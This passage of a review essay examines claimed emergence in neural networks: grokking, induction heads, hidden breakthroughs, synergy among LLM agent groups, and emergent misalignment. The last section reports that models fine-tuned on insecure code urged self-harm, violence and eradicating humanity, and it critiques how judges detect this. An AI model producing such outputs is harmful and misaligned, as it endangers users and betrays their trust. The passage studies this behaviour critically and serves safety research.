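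The disagreement affects some uses of a mechanism more than others. If an intervention, such as deleting five frequencies, ruins a network's addition, any later theory has to explain that result. The general algorithm that researchers infer from such results is less certain, because two different descriptions can fit all the tests run so far. This may not matter for deciding whether a network meets the compression condition, since either description would be far shorter than a list of weights. It does matter for a progress measure, because researchers build the measure from the description, and a wrong description may lead them to track the wrong thing.

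### Induction heads in language models

Barez and colleagues note that grokking occurs almost exclusively in narrow, closed tasks, and that nobody has shown that its numerical results carry over to training large language models. Those models usually see much more data and repeat it far fewer times. The best evidence of an internal transition in language models concerns a different mechanism, the induction head.

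An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head finds the token that followed the earlier B and predicts C. To see when this ability appears, Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) used the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, which measures how much a model benefits from a longer context. In their models, this difference changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period, but the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

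To test whether the formation of induction heads causes the change in behaviour or only coincides with it, Olsson and colleagues modified the networks' design. An induction head needs information about the token before each position, which a head in an earlier layer normally supplies. The researchers built this step into the architecture so that the whole circuit could form in a single layer. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and the transition came earlier in deeper models. This is good independent evidence that the circuit's formation drives the change in behaviour.

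Similar evidence comes from models trained to fill in missing words. Their attention heads begin to follow grammatical relations during a sharp drop in loss, before scores on a grammar test improve. Suppressing this pattern delays the improvement. In both cases, researchers first had to decide which ability and which structure to look for.

A model's behaviour can change sharply even when no single component does. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads each gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the abrupt transition. They also report that an algorithm can persist while different components take over running it. A marker based on one head could therefore miss the transition or register a change that made no difference to what the model could do.

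### Hidden breakthroughs

A model's average loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns hundreds of skills suddenly, each at a different time. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for these sudden changes without choosing a skill in advance. They split the loss both by example and by direction in parameter space.

Splitting by example means following the loss on each token separately. Splitting by direction uses the fact that training moves a network's parameters through a space with one dimension per parameter. Between two checkpoints, the change in the loss on one example that comes from movement along a given direction is roughly:

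Change in loss = slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved + a correction for curvature

Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions in parameter space along which the loss had the highest curvature, then discarded those along which the average loss did not fall. For each remaining direction, they used an algorithm to group tokens whose losses changed similarly during training. They call the method POLCA and assume that tokens in the same group depend on the same skill.

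They first tried POLCA on a network with nine million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. This task has known skills to check against, because each digit of an answer has a known position and either needs a carried 1 or doesn't. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered the positions fairly well but not the carrying. In the group with the highest proportion of carries, only 51% of the tokens needed one. That proportion was 97% with POLCA and 79% with an older method that splits the loss by individual parameter.

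This is a fair test against ground truth because the carry labels do not depend on the loss curves. But the figures describe the best group each method produced, and POLCA regroups the tokens for every direction, so it has more chances to produce a very pure group by luck. Its result would be more convincing if it were compared with the best score from the same number of random groups.

Kangaslahti and colleagues' method for dating breakthroughs is also lenient. They date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and call it hidden if, on average, this comes after the ordinary loss has levelled off. By this standard, 36% of POLCA's groups had hidden breakthroughs, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. However, even a gentle curve has a point of greatest acceleration, so the formula gives a date without showing that anything sudden happened, and readers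 have to judge the sharpness from the graphs.

The second experiment used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, where nobody has a list of the skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded four of 30 directions and found that 22 of the remaining 26 had at least one group they could label with one or two parts of speech. One group, for example, contained cases of predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Because they chose the labels by looking at the groups' contents, the labels show that people can interpret the groups but are not independent evidence that the model acquired a skill at that point. It would help to know how often random groups of tokens get equally simple labels. A stronger test would be to delete the relevant direction and check whether the model lost that skill in particular.

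### Word counts in a small Shakespeare model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, reported a transition in a model with only 3.6 million parameters that learned to write one character at a time from a small collection of Shakespeare's text. They had the model generate text at many points over 600 epochs and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the collection. They repeated the training with five random seeds.

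Between epochs 230 and 250, several statistics changed together, although the loss curves were smooth. The average length of correct words began an S-shaped rise from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. Hong and Hong also divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and calculated the index of dispersion:

D = variance of the counts ÷ mean of the counts

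D is 1 when events occur independently and follow a Poisson distribution, and lower when the counts are more regular. D fell from near 1 to well below it for correct words, and rose towards 1 for incorrect words. Hong and Hong interpret this reversal as a sign that the model had reorganised how it produces words.

The fixed window size is a simpler explanation for most of the reversal. A Poisson count has no upper limit, but a window of 21 words cannot contain more than 21 correct ones. If each word is independently correct with probability p, the mean count is 21p and the variance is 21p(1 − p), so D equals 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p grows from 0.1 to 0.9, D falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones. The reversal would happen even if the model improved steadily and its correct words fell at random positions. The Poisson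 distribution is therefore a poor null model, because it does not describe the counts expected without a reorganisation.

This calculation does not explain why D for correct words briefly returned towards 1 during the transition, which could reflect a temporary fall in the share of correct words or something more interesting. Hong and Hong take the peak in incorrect vocabulary as evidence that the model had to get worse before it got better, as some physical systems must cross a barrier between two states. But the peak is in the number of different errors, which could rise even while the share of errors fell, because a model that starts to write longer strings has many more ways to misspell a word.

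Hong and Hong answer the metric objection by arguing that a scoring artefact could hardly make so many continuous measures change at once. However, all the measures come from the same generated text, and most of them depend on how many words are correct and how long the words are, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate instruments would be. The repeated seeds do show that the timing was consistent. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they have not established a link between their statistics and changes inside the network, so by the standard of Krakauer and colleagues the study has found a change in behaviour that still needs a mechanism.

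### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how precisely a network's parameters must be set to keep its loss low. Any trained network is surrounded by a region of slightly different parameter settings with almost the same loss. The coefficient describes how fast this region shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller. Measuring it does not require a known mechanism or any generated text.

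A model with two parameters, x and y, illustrates this. If the loss is x² + y², both parameters matter, and the settings with a loss below ε form a disc with area πε. Reducing ε to a hundredth of its value shrinks the area to a hundredth. If the loss is x², y has no effect, and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so the same reduction shrinks the strip only to a tenth. The area is proportional to ε raised to the power of the coefficient, which is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. In simple cases like these, the coefficient is half the number of directions in which a change increases the loss. In real networks it need not be a whole or half number, and researchers estimate it by sampling nearby settings at random.

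The coefficient can change while the loss does not, because two networks with the same loss may depend on very different numbers of finely tuned parameters. Researchers therefore track it through training and look for when its behaviour shifts. According to Barez and colleagues, these shifts in transformers coincide with changes that other methods had already identified, such as stages in the formation of attention structures.

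That match is independent evidence because the other methods do not use the coefficient, but it covers only known transitions. If the coefficient shifts where no one has found a development, the shift may reflect a new development or be a false alarm. Studies of single attention heads offer a way to investigate. In a two-layer transformer, researchers calculated the coefficient for each head separately and found that heads with the same function had similar curves. The analysis also led them to an undocumented circuit that handles common sequences of tokens, including sequences interrupted by other text. Calculating the coefficient on one kind of text at a time also indicates what a head specialises in. On computer code, for example, changing the weights of the heads that handle common sequences affected the loss much less than changing those of the induction heads. These calculations require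 a lot of computation, and so far researchers have made them only for toy models.

Barez and colleagues write that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened, and that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is also retrospective. Researchers find a mechanism in a finished model, choose a quantity that tracks it, and then calculate that quantity for saved checkpoints. A prospective test would fix the quantity and its alarm level before training began, then count both false alarms and abilities that appeared without an alarm. It would also need several training runs, because Barez and colleagues report that abilities generally appear at similar stages across random seeds but some runs differ substantially.

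## Synergy in groups of AI agents

Some claims of emergence concern groups of agents rather than changes inside a single network. For emergence, Riedl and Rosas require that the parts of a system jointly carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone. They apply this standard to groups of agents, to the components of a language model, and to people working with AI. They argue that the standard, unlike the 2022 definition of an emergent ability, does not depend on how researchers score performance.

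### Mutual information and its four parts

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty before anyone looks at it. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Flips of two unrelated coins have zero mutual information, while a fair coin flip and a perfect record of it have one bit.

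Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry about a target Y into four terms:

- **Redundant information (Red)** is available from either source alone.
- **Information unique to X₁ (Un₁)** is available from X₁ but not from X₂.
- **Information unique to X₂ (Un₂)** is available from X₂ but not from X₁.
- **Synergistic information (Syn)** is available only from both sources together.

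The terms must satisfy three equations:

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or of two coin flips. Y is 1 if the coins land differently and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only one coin still has a 50% chance of guessing Y, so each coin alone carries no information about it. Both coins together determine Y, so they carry one bit of information about it. None of the four terms can be negative, so the first two equations make Red, Un₁ and Un₂ zero, and the whole bit is synergy. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) also uses an exclusive-or to illustrate synergy.

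Now suppose the second coin always copies the first, and Y is the side they both show. Each coin carries one bit about Y, but seeing both adds nothing. The equations then give one bit of redundancy and zero for everything else.

These two examples have only one solution, but most cases do not, because there are three equations and four unknowns. Researchers therefore need another rule. A common one is the minimum rule:

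Red = the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y)

The minimum rule compares only the amount of information each source provides about the target, so two sources that provide equal amounts of completely different information count as fully redundant. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rule can give nonzero redundancy for uncorrelated sources. They describe it as standard for variables that follow a bell curve, but possibly unsuitable for others.

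The number of terms also grows so fast with the number of sources that a full decomposition becomes impractical at about six. Researchers studying larger groups have to look at pairs or use a summary score.

### Three tests for a group

Riedl and Rosas describe three tests that compare a group's state at one time with its state a fixed number of steps later.

- **Emergence capacity** treats the current states of two agents as the sources and their joint future state as the target. The pair's score is the synergy term, and the group's score is the median over all pairs. The test cannot detect synergy that requires three or more agents.
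- **The unique information criterion** applies to a signal V that describes the whole group, such as the sum of its members' guesses. V is emergent if it carries information about the agents' future states that no individual agent carries. Riedl and Rosas consider this the most rigorous test, but it requires detailed statistics on every part of the system.
- **The practical criterion** compares how well V predicts its own future with how well the individual agents predict it. Its score is called Psi:

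Ψ = I(V now; V later) − the sum over all agents of I(agent now; V later)

A positive Ψ counts as a sign of synergy. Suppose two coins change at random every round, but they either always match or always differ. If V records whether they match, it provides one bit of information about its own future, while neither coin alone provides any information about V's future, so Ψ is 1.

Suppose ten agents all repeat the same random bit, and V is that bit. V carries one bit of information about V's future, but so does each agent, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. Ψ subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. A highly redundant group can therefore get a negative score even if it also has synergy, and Riedl and Rosas treat negative scores as inconclusive.

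### The number-guessing experiment

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied the capacity test and the practical criterion to groups of ten agents. In each round, every agent picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the group's size or each other's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

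Guessing numbers that add up to a target is hard for agents that reason alike, because they all change their guesses in the same way. If the target is 204 and all ten agents guess 20, the total is 200, which is too low. If they all move to 21, the total is 210, which is too high. To reach 204, they have to make different guesses from each other, for example with six agents guessing 20 and four guessing 21.

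Riedl ran 200 groups of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in each of three conditions. In the Plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The Persona condition also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The ToM condition, named after theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others are thinking), kept the personas and added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and choose a guess that complemented theirs. The success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions.

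To calculate the scores, Riedl measured how far each guess was from an equal share of the target and sorted these values into two bins. The group signal was the total error. Mutual information estimates from short runs tend to be too high because chance patterns look like information. He therefore compared the scores with null models, which are versions of the data without the effect of interest. One null model swaps guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any individual roles. Another rearranges the rounds in blocks. He also tried removing linear trends from each agent's guesses, and removing the behaviour of a simple program that only does binary search.

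Ψ was significantly above zero in all three conditions after correction with the block-shuffled null model and removal of linear trends, but the effect was small, with a median of about 0.07 bits. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant Ψ, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The combined result was still highly significant, so the data support a slight tendency toward positive Ψ across hundreds of groups but provide only weak evidence about any single group.

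On the capacity test, 37% of Plain groups, 44% of Persona groups and 18% of ToM groups had significant synergy. The ToM groups had the lowest share, although Riedl describes them as the most integrated. When he repeated the test with three bins instead of two, the pattern depended on the null model. The table shows the p-values for synergy above zero, with values below 0.05 conventionally considered significant.

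| Removed from the data before testing | Plain | Persona | ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear trends | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Binary-search behaviour | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl prefers the second row because it removes patterns that arise when agents follow the feedback independently. This is sensible because shared feedback can make agents move together without any division of labour. On this reading, only the ToM agents had synergy beyond what the feedback produces. But a p-value of 0.025 is modest evidence after so many tests, and the choice of null model reverses the conclusion about every condition.

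Other measurements give clearer support for a difference between the prompts. Riedl calculated how much information the current guesses of three agents jointly gave about the group's next error. This was close to zero in the Plain and Persona groups and clearly positive in the ToM groups. But adding a third agent to the most informative pair added little information, so he attributes the ToM groups' stability to alignment between pairs. In a separate statistical model that does not use information theory, agents differed more consistently from one another when they had personas, and still more with the ToM prompt.

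### Synergy and success

Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, a significant interaction (p = 0.014), but neither predicted success on its own. Riedl argues that redundancy keeps the agents working towards the same target, while synergy lets them contribute different amounts. In the example with a target of 204, the agents must all respond to the feedback, but not all in the same way.

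Measuring this relationship is difficult because a group stops playing when it wins. Unsuccessful groups play longer and have more time to develop synergy, which could make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy only over the first ten rounds. About 23% of the groups had finished by then, so he reweighted the remaining groups to compensate. He also estimated how much the ToM prompt improved success by increasing synergy. The estimate was positive but just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

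Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups based on the small Llama 3.1 8B won 5.5% to 14% of their games, while groups based on the three larger models won 51% to 75%. One of the larger models, Qwen3, often got stuck in its reasoning because it could not reconcile binary search with feedback that depended on other agents' guesses. Riedl reduced the problem by telling it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering. The larger models showed evidence of synergy on most tests, but the evidence all comes from one game, and he did not test whether a group outperforms a single agent.

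### Two agents that never interact

Two agents that never interact are a useful negative case. Each draws a random bit before the first round and repeats it in every round. Hardly anyone would call their joint behaviour emergent.

Let V be the sum of the two bits. It is 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/4, which gives it an uncertainty of 1.5 bits. The sum never changes, so its present value carries all 1.5 bits about its future value. Learning one agent's bit leaves two equally likely sums and therefore one bit of uncertainty, so each agent carries 0.5 bits. The practical score is

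Ψ = 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits

The practical criterion therefore gives a false positive. With ten such agents, Ψ would be about 1.9 bits.

The capacity test also gives a false positive under the minimum rule. Each agent carries one bit about the pair's future state, and together they carry two. The rule counts one bit as redundant even though the agents' bits are unrelated, which leaves no unique information and one bit of synergy.

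Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a different definition of the terms in 2014 that fixes the capacity test, and *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* adopts it. Under this definition, each agent has one unique bit, and there is no redundancy or synergy. But Ψ does not use a redundancy rule, so it stays at 0.5. Knowing two independent numbers together gives more information about their sum than the total from knowing each one alone, whether or not anything connects them.

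Other rules give the same result as the minimum rule. In an appendix, Riedl and Rosas describe one that measures how much information a signal can carry about the target while carrying none about either source alone. A signal that shows only whether the two bits match meets this condition and carries one bit about the pair, so this rule also gives one bit of synergy between the agents.

Riedl and Rosas describe the positive scores in the guessing game as confirming emergence, which requires a positive score to rule out cases like the two agents. A defender could reply that the proposal makes synergy necessary for emergence, not sufficient, so the two agents would meet one requirement without being emergent. That reply would defend the requirement, but not the use of positive scores as confirmation.

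### Null models and persistent agents

Riedl's procedure would not report synergy for agents whose bits never change. He calculates the scores from one group's rounds at a time, and agents that never vary provide no information within a single run. The 0.5 bits appear only when someone pools many runs in which the agents drew different bits. Even then, rearranging the rounds leaves each run unchanged, so the null model gets the same score as the real data and the corrected score is zero.

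Agents that occasionally change are a harder case. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance each round of switching its bit, independently of the other. Its successive values are then correlated with each other, which is called autocorrelation. The table gives the scores in bits for very long runs, calculated using the minimum rule for redundancy.

| Version of the data | Capacity test | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
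| Original | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Blocks of two rounds rearranged | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Bits swapped between agents within each round | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Each agent's series shifted in time separately | 0.53 | 0.16 |

Rearranging the blocks destroys much of the autocorrelation, so the original data score well above this null model on both tests, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the agents have synergy. Removing linear trends would not help, because the switches are random. Swapping bits between agents gives the correct result for Ψ but not for the capacity test. Shifting each agent's series separately gives the correct result on both tests, because it preserves each agent's own pattern over time and breaks only the alignment between agents.

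Riedl's paper leaves it unclear which kind of null model he used. The main text describes one that preserves each agent's dynamics while disrupting the alignment between agents, which resembles the last row of the table. The appendix instead describes rearranging blocks of rounds for all agents together, which resembles the second row and is intended to deal with autocorrelation. If the appendix is accurate, persistent agents with no connection could have passed the test. The agents in the experiment probably were persistent to some extent, because each prompt listed the agent's own earlier guesses. The reported synergy could still be real, since the agents also shared feedback, but the null model in the appendix cannot distinguish the effect of shared feedback from that of persistence.

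Riedl also checked his results with a second redundancy rule. That rule gives the same answer as the minimum rule for both the fixed and the switching agents, so agreement between the two would not expose the mistake. To address this problem, Riedl and Rosas's later reporting guidelines recommend a second measure from a different family that could disagree with the first. They also recommend checking the calculation on artificial cases with known answers, including one where the minimum rule and the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues give different answers.

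### Choices the theory leaves open

Riedl and Rosas write that their theory does not determine the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy measure. In a language model, for example, a part could be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. In the guessing game, Riedl compared each round with the next because groups tend to alternate between totals that are too high and too low. A pattern that spans five rounds might need a longer interval.

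Whether a test finds synergy can depend on the choice of target. For the two agents with fixed bits, if the target is the first agent's next value, the first agent carries all the information and there is no synergy. If the target is whether the two bits match, there is one bit of synergy under any rule, because this is the exclusive-or example. A researcher who can choose any target can therefore find synergy between any two unrelated coins. Riedl and Rosas limit this freedom by requiring the target to be relevant to the task. But in the guessing game the relevant quantity is a sum, and sums produce a positive Ψ even for independent agents. Their criterion may not depend on how researchers score performance, but it does depend on which target they choose, which is a very similar problem.

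They reply that researchers should justify these choices on theoretical grounds and test whether the result survives reasonable alternatives. They do not expect a single best redundancy measure, because some of the properties people want from one are incompatible. They accept that simpler measures are often more practical, but argue that ordinary mutual information mixes redundancy with synergy, so researchers need the decomposition's four terms to explain what a simpler measure has detected.

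Another objection is that attention heads, groups of agents and human-AI teams are too different for one theory to cover. Riedl and Rosas agree that the mechanisms differ, but think the same kinds of information could matter in all three. They offer predictions to test this, including that text requiring reasoning about other people's beliefs should activate the most synergistic parts of a language model.

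These replies make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. In the 1999 surprise test, two observers may disagree just because they react differently to the same program. Researchers who disagree about synergy can compare their targets, timescales and null models, and calculate how changing one of these affects the result. But if both sets of choices are reasonable and the results still differ, the theory does not determine who is right.

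### Interventions on synergistic parts

A statistical score cannot show that synergy causes good performance, so some researchers have tried changing the parts of a network that appear most synergistic. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured the strength of each attention head's output while language models wrote 100-token responses. They calculated synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads and ranked the heads by synergy minus redundancy. In several model families, the middle layers were the most synergistic, a pattern they call a synergistic core. In the model Pythia-1B, this core was absent early in training and appeared gradually.

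Disabling attention heads one by one, starting with the most synergistic, changed the models' predictions more than disabling them in random order. Adding random noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to random heads, while adding it to the most redundant heads lowered them least. In another experiment, only half of a small model's heads were trained. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half improved the mathematics score more than training a random half or the redundant half. With supervised training on example solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

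These interventions are good evidence that the ranking identifies important heads, but weaker evidence that the heads matter because of their synergy. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, which may be important for other reasons. A better control would disable random heads from the same layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also reduced each head's output to a single number, its overall size, which they acknowledge leaves out most of the information a head may carry.

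In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024), Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo studied synergy during grokking, the delayed jump in test accuracy. They trained small networks on addition modulo 97 and sorted 250 neurons into ten groups. To find the most synergistic combination of groups, they used O-information, a score that is negative when synergy outweighs redundancy and positive when redundancy outweighs synergy. Synergy peaked early in networks that later grokked, while networks with too much weight decay had lower synergy and never grokked. Researchers can use this measure without knowing how the network does the addition, whereas Nanda and colleagues derived their measures from an algorithm they had recovered.

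To test for causation, Clauw and colleagues extracted the synergistic neurons and trained them with all the others set to zero. In one setting, this smaller network grokked sooner than the full one. But in the networks with the clearest rise in synergy, the remaining neurons did not perform very differently when trained alone. They call the causal evidence preliminary and say they need better ways to identify the relevant neurons.

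Riedl and Rosas cite this work as partial support for their prediction that a network shifts from redundancy to synergy when its test accuracy jumps, but the reported timing fits poorly. In the experiment with low weight decay, synergy rose before test accuracy did, then fell as accuracy and redundancy increased. An early peak in synergy might still be a useful warning of grokking, but Clauw and colleagues say that confirming this will take more models and statistical tests.

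## The onset of emergent misalignment

Emergence can also be a change in a model's character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and argued for eradicating humanity. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, meaning they conflicted with human values, compared with none of the original model's answers.

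Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for an educational purpose. Neither control produced emergent misalignment, so insecure code alone is not enough to cause it, and the context in which the assistant supplies the code also matters.

"Emergent" here means that nobody trained the model to have the property, not that the property appears with scale. Researchers test for it by comparing one model before and after fine-tuning. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. Two Gemma 3 models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters changed by almost the same amount, while a newer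 Gemma model with 31 billion parameters changed much less.

### The judge and its two cut-offs

No exam has an answer key for character, so researchers usually ask a second language model to act as a judge. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the fine-tuned model open-ended questions and collect many answers to each.
2. Have the judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, where 100 means fully aligned with human values.
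3. Have the judge score the same answer from 0 to 100 for coherence, ignoring whether it is harmful.
4. Count an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50.

The coherence score is used because fine-tuning can damage a model, and a garbled answer is not evidence of misalignment. Domingues and colleagues calculate the misalignment rate among coherent answers only. But in their experiments, the share of coherent answers from one model, Qwen3-8B, fell by 26.5 percentage points on average, so its misalignment rate describes a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers.

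The cut-offs affect both the reported rate of misalignment and the date of onset. In the invented figures below, a judge scores 100 coherent answers at each of five points in training, and onset is the first point at which at least 10% are misaligned.

| Training step | Alignment below 20 | Alignment below 30 | Alignment below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| 100 | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| 150 | 3% | 11% | 22% |
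| 200 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 250 | 18% | 27% | 36% |
| **Onset** | **Step 200** | **Step 150** | **Step 100** |

The answers are the same in every column, but the final rate ranges from 18% to 36% and the onset moves by 100 steps. The coherence cut-off can also move the onset. Suppose 20 of the answers at step 150 have coherence scores between 50 and 70, including five of the 11 with alignment scores below 30. Raising the coherence cut-off to 70 leaves six misaligned answers out of 80, or 7.5%, which moves the onset past step 150.

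Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same real outputs with different judges and different rules for scores that fall exactly on a cut-off. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also criticise many judge prompts for including leading phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful".

Domingues and colleagues got steadier results across 15 combinations of cut-offs. The ranking of their eight models hardly changed, and the size of the effect was fairly stable. One likely reason is that they average all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking a single score. Few averages land exactly on 30, so the rule for borderline scores matters less. However, their test compares models before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the date of onset is equally stable.

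### Agreement between judges and people

The scores are only useful if the judge can recognise misalignment. To check this, Domingues and colleagues had one person label 425 responses without seeing the judges' scores. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the responses they held back for the final test, the two judges, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, averaged 0.59 and 0.60 across eight types of behaviour. Agreement was lowest on responses about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, at 0.30 for both judges, and was also low for deception. The figures for these two types each come from only about 22 responses.

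The two judges agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.80, much more closely than with the human. The difficult cases deliberately included in the human-labelled set explain part of the gap. But when the researchers reweighted an earlier set of labelled responses to match the ordinary mix of cases, agreement with the human fell to 0.59 and 0.53, though these estimates are imprecise. The judges therefore probably share some mistakes, which averaging their results would not remove.

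Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a similar level of agreement using a different statistic. Their judge's scores correlated at 0.60 with human scores on 200 responses, and at an average of 0.60 with scores from two other companies' judges on 1,000 responses. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that their judge is reliable. The judge is adequate for comparing averages over hundreds of prompts, but much less so for deciding whether a particular answer is misaligned.

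A constant error in a judge's scores is less harmful for dating the onset than an error that changes during training. If the judge always scores answers five points too low, the estimated onset shifts by a similar amount in every run. But fine-tuning also changes the length and tone of answers, so if the judge gives blunt answers lower scores, those scores could indicate an onset when only the style has changed.

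### Known training data as partial ground truth

Researchers who study emergent misalignment have an advantage over those who study jumps in ability, because they choose the fine-tuning data themselves. They can fine-tune a second copy of the same model on harmless data and check whether the marker of misalignment also appears there.

The best controls keep the questions and change only the answers. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained one copy of each model on bad answers and another on good answers to the same questions. They report changes as a share of the room a model had left to get worse:

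Shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model whose rate of deceptive answers rises from 70% to 85% has a shift of 0.5, because the rise covers half the distance to 100%. Averaged over four behaviours that the judges check against a reference answer, such as hallucination and flattery, the shift was 0.26 for models fine-tuned on bad answers and −0.02 for those fine-tuned on good ones. This rules out the questions and fine-tuning itself as the main causes. Loss of ability is also unlikely to explain the shift, since the two groups' scores on ability tests differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average.

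The original insecure-code dataset lacks such a close control. It shares less than 5% of its prompts with the secure-code dataset, so a difference between models trained on the two could come partly from the prompts.

Domingues and colleagues also exclude test questions on the subjects of the fine-tuning data, because a model that was trained to give bad medical advice and then gives more of it is only doing what it was trained to do. They count the change as emergent only if both the question and the harmful content are outside the training subject.

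Knowing that a model was trained on harmful data does not establish that it became misaligned. One model in the study, Qwen3.8-27B, was trained on all 13 harmful datasets but had an average shift of 0.001. The researchers suspect that their fine-tuning method could not reach enough of the model's unusual architecture. A marker that classified this model as misaligned because of its training data would produce a false positive.

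Harmless data can also produce positive results. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on scatological material. The judge classified 5.88% of coherent answers as misaligned after the first fine-tuning and 4.52% after the second. Gupta and colleagues treat these rates as a baseline that a claim of emergent misalignment should exceed, but the researchers who first tried these datasets presented their results as further cases of emergent misalignment. The positive results are correct if the term covers any unintended harmful change, but false positives if it means that a model has generalised from harmful examples.

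### A turn in the learned weights

Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the moment when emergent misalignment begins in "model organisms", simplified cases that are easier to study. They kept the original model's weights fixed and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The simplest adapter consists of two vectors, A and B. A determines how strongly an input activates the adapter, and B is the direction in which the adapter then changes the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning changes only these two vectors, so researchers can follow the change closely.

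Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, explain how to detect a sudden rotation of a vector during training. At each training step, they draw one arrow from the current vector to the vector five steps earlier and another to the vector five steps later, then calculate the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The cosine is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn, and +1 if it doubles back. They leave out steps where the arrows are very short, because the direction of such arrows is mostly noise.

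Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour and linked it to a rotation of this kind. If the link held generally, developers could look for the onset in the weights and rely less on a judge.

Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the link with Qwen2.5-14B. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also ran the sequence in the opposite order. At intervals they collected 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and scored them with GPT-4o-mini. The model became misaligned, and the vectors turned sharply around step 200 of the first risky phase. But this turn did not match the rise in misaligned answers, and the vectors turned many times in later phases, including phases of safe training.

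The turns during safe training are the more serious problem for the marker because they are false alarms. The researchers switched the data themselves, so they knew the model was learning safe advice when the marker signaled the onset of misalignment.

The mismatch at step 200 is weaker evidence because Rao and colleagues calculated the rotation in a run with the simplest adapter but compared it with misalignment scores from a run with a much larger one. They also measured behaviour less often than rotation, so the timing of the behavioural change is less precise. Their results cast doubt on the rotation as a general sign of misalignment but don't rule out the link that Turner and colleagues saw in their own runs.

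In the same experiment, a superficial feature of the data distorted a result about timing. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through a second round of risky training. But Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, retraining the realigned model on risky advice made it misaligned again. Its apparent resistance had come largely from the difference in length.

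### Order parameters from the answers

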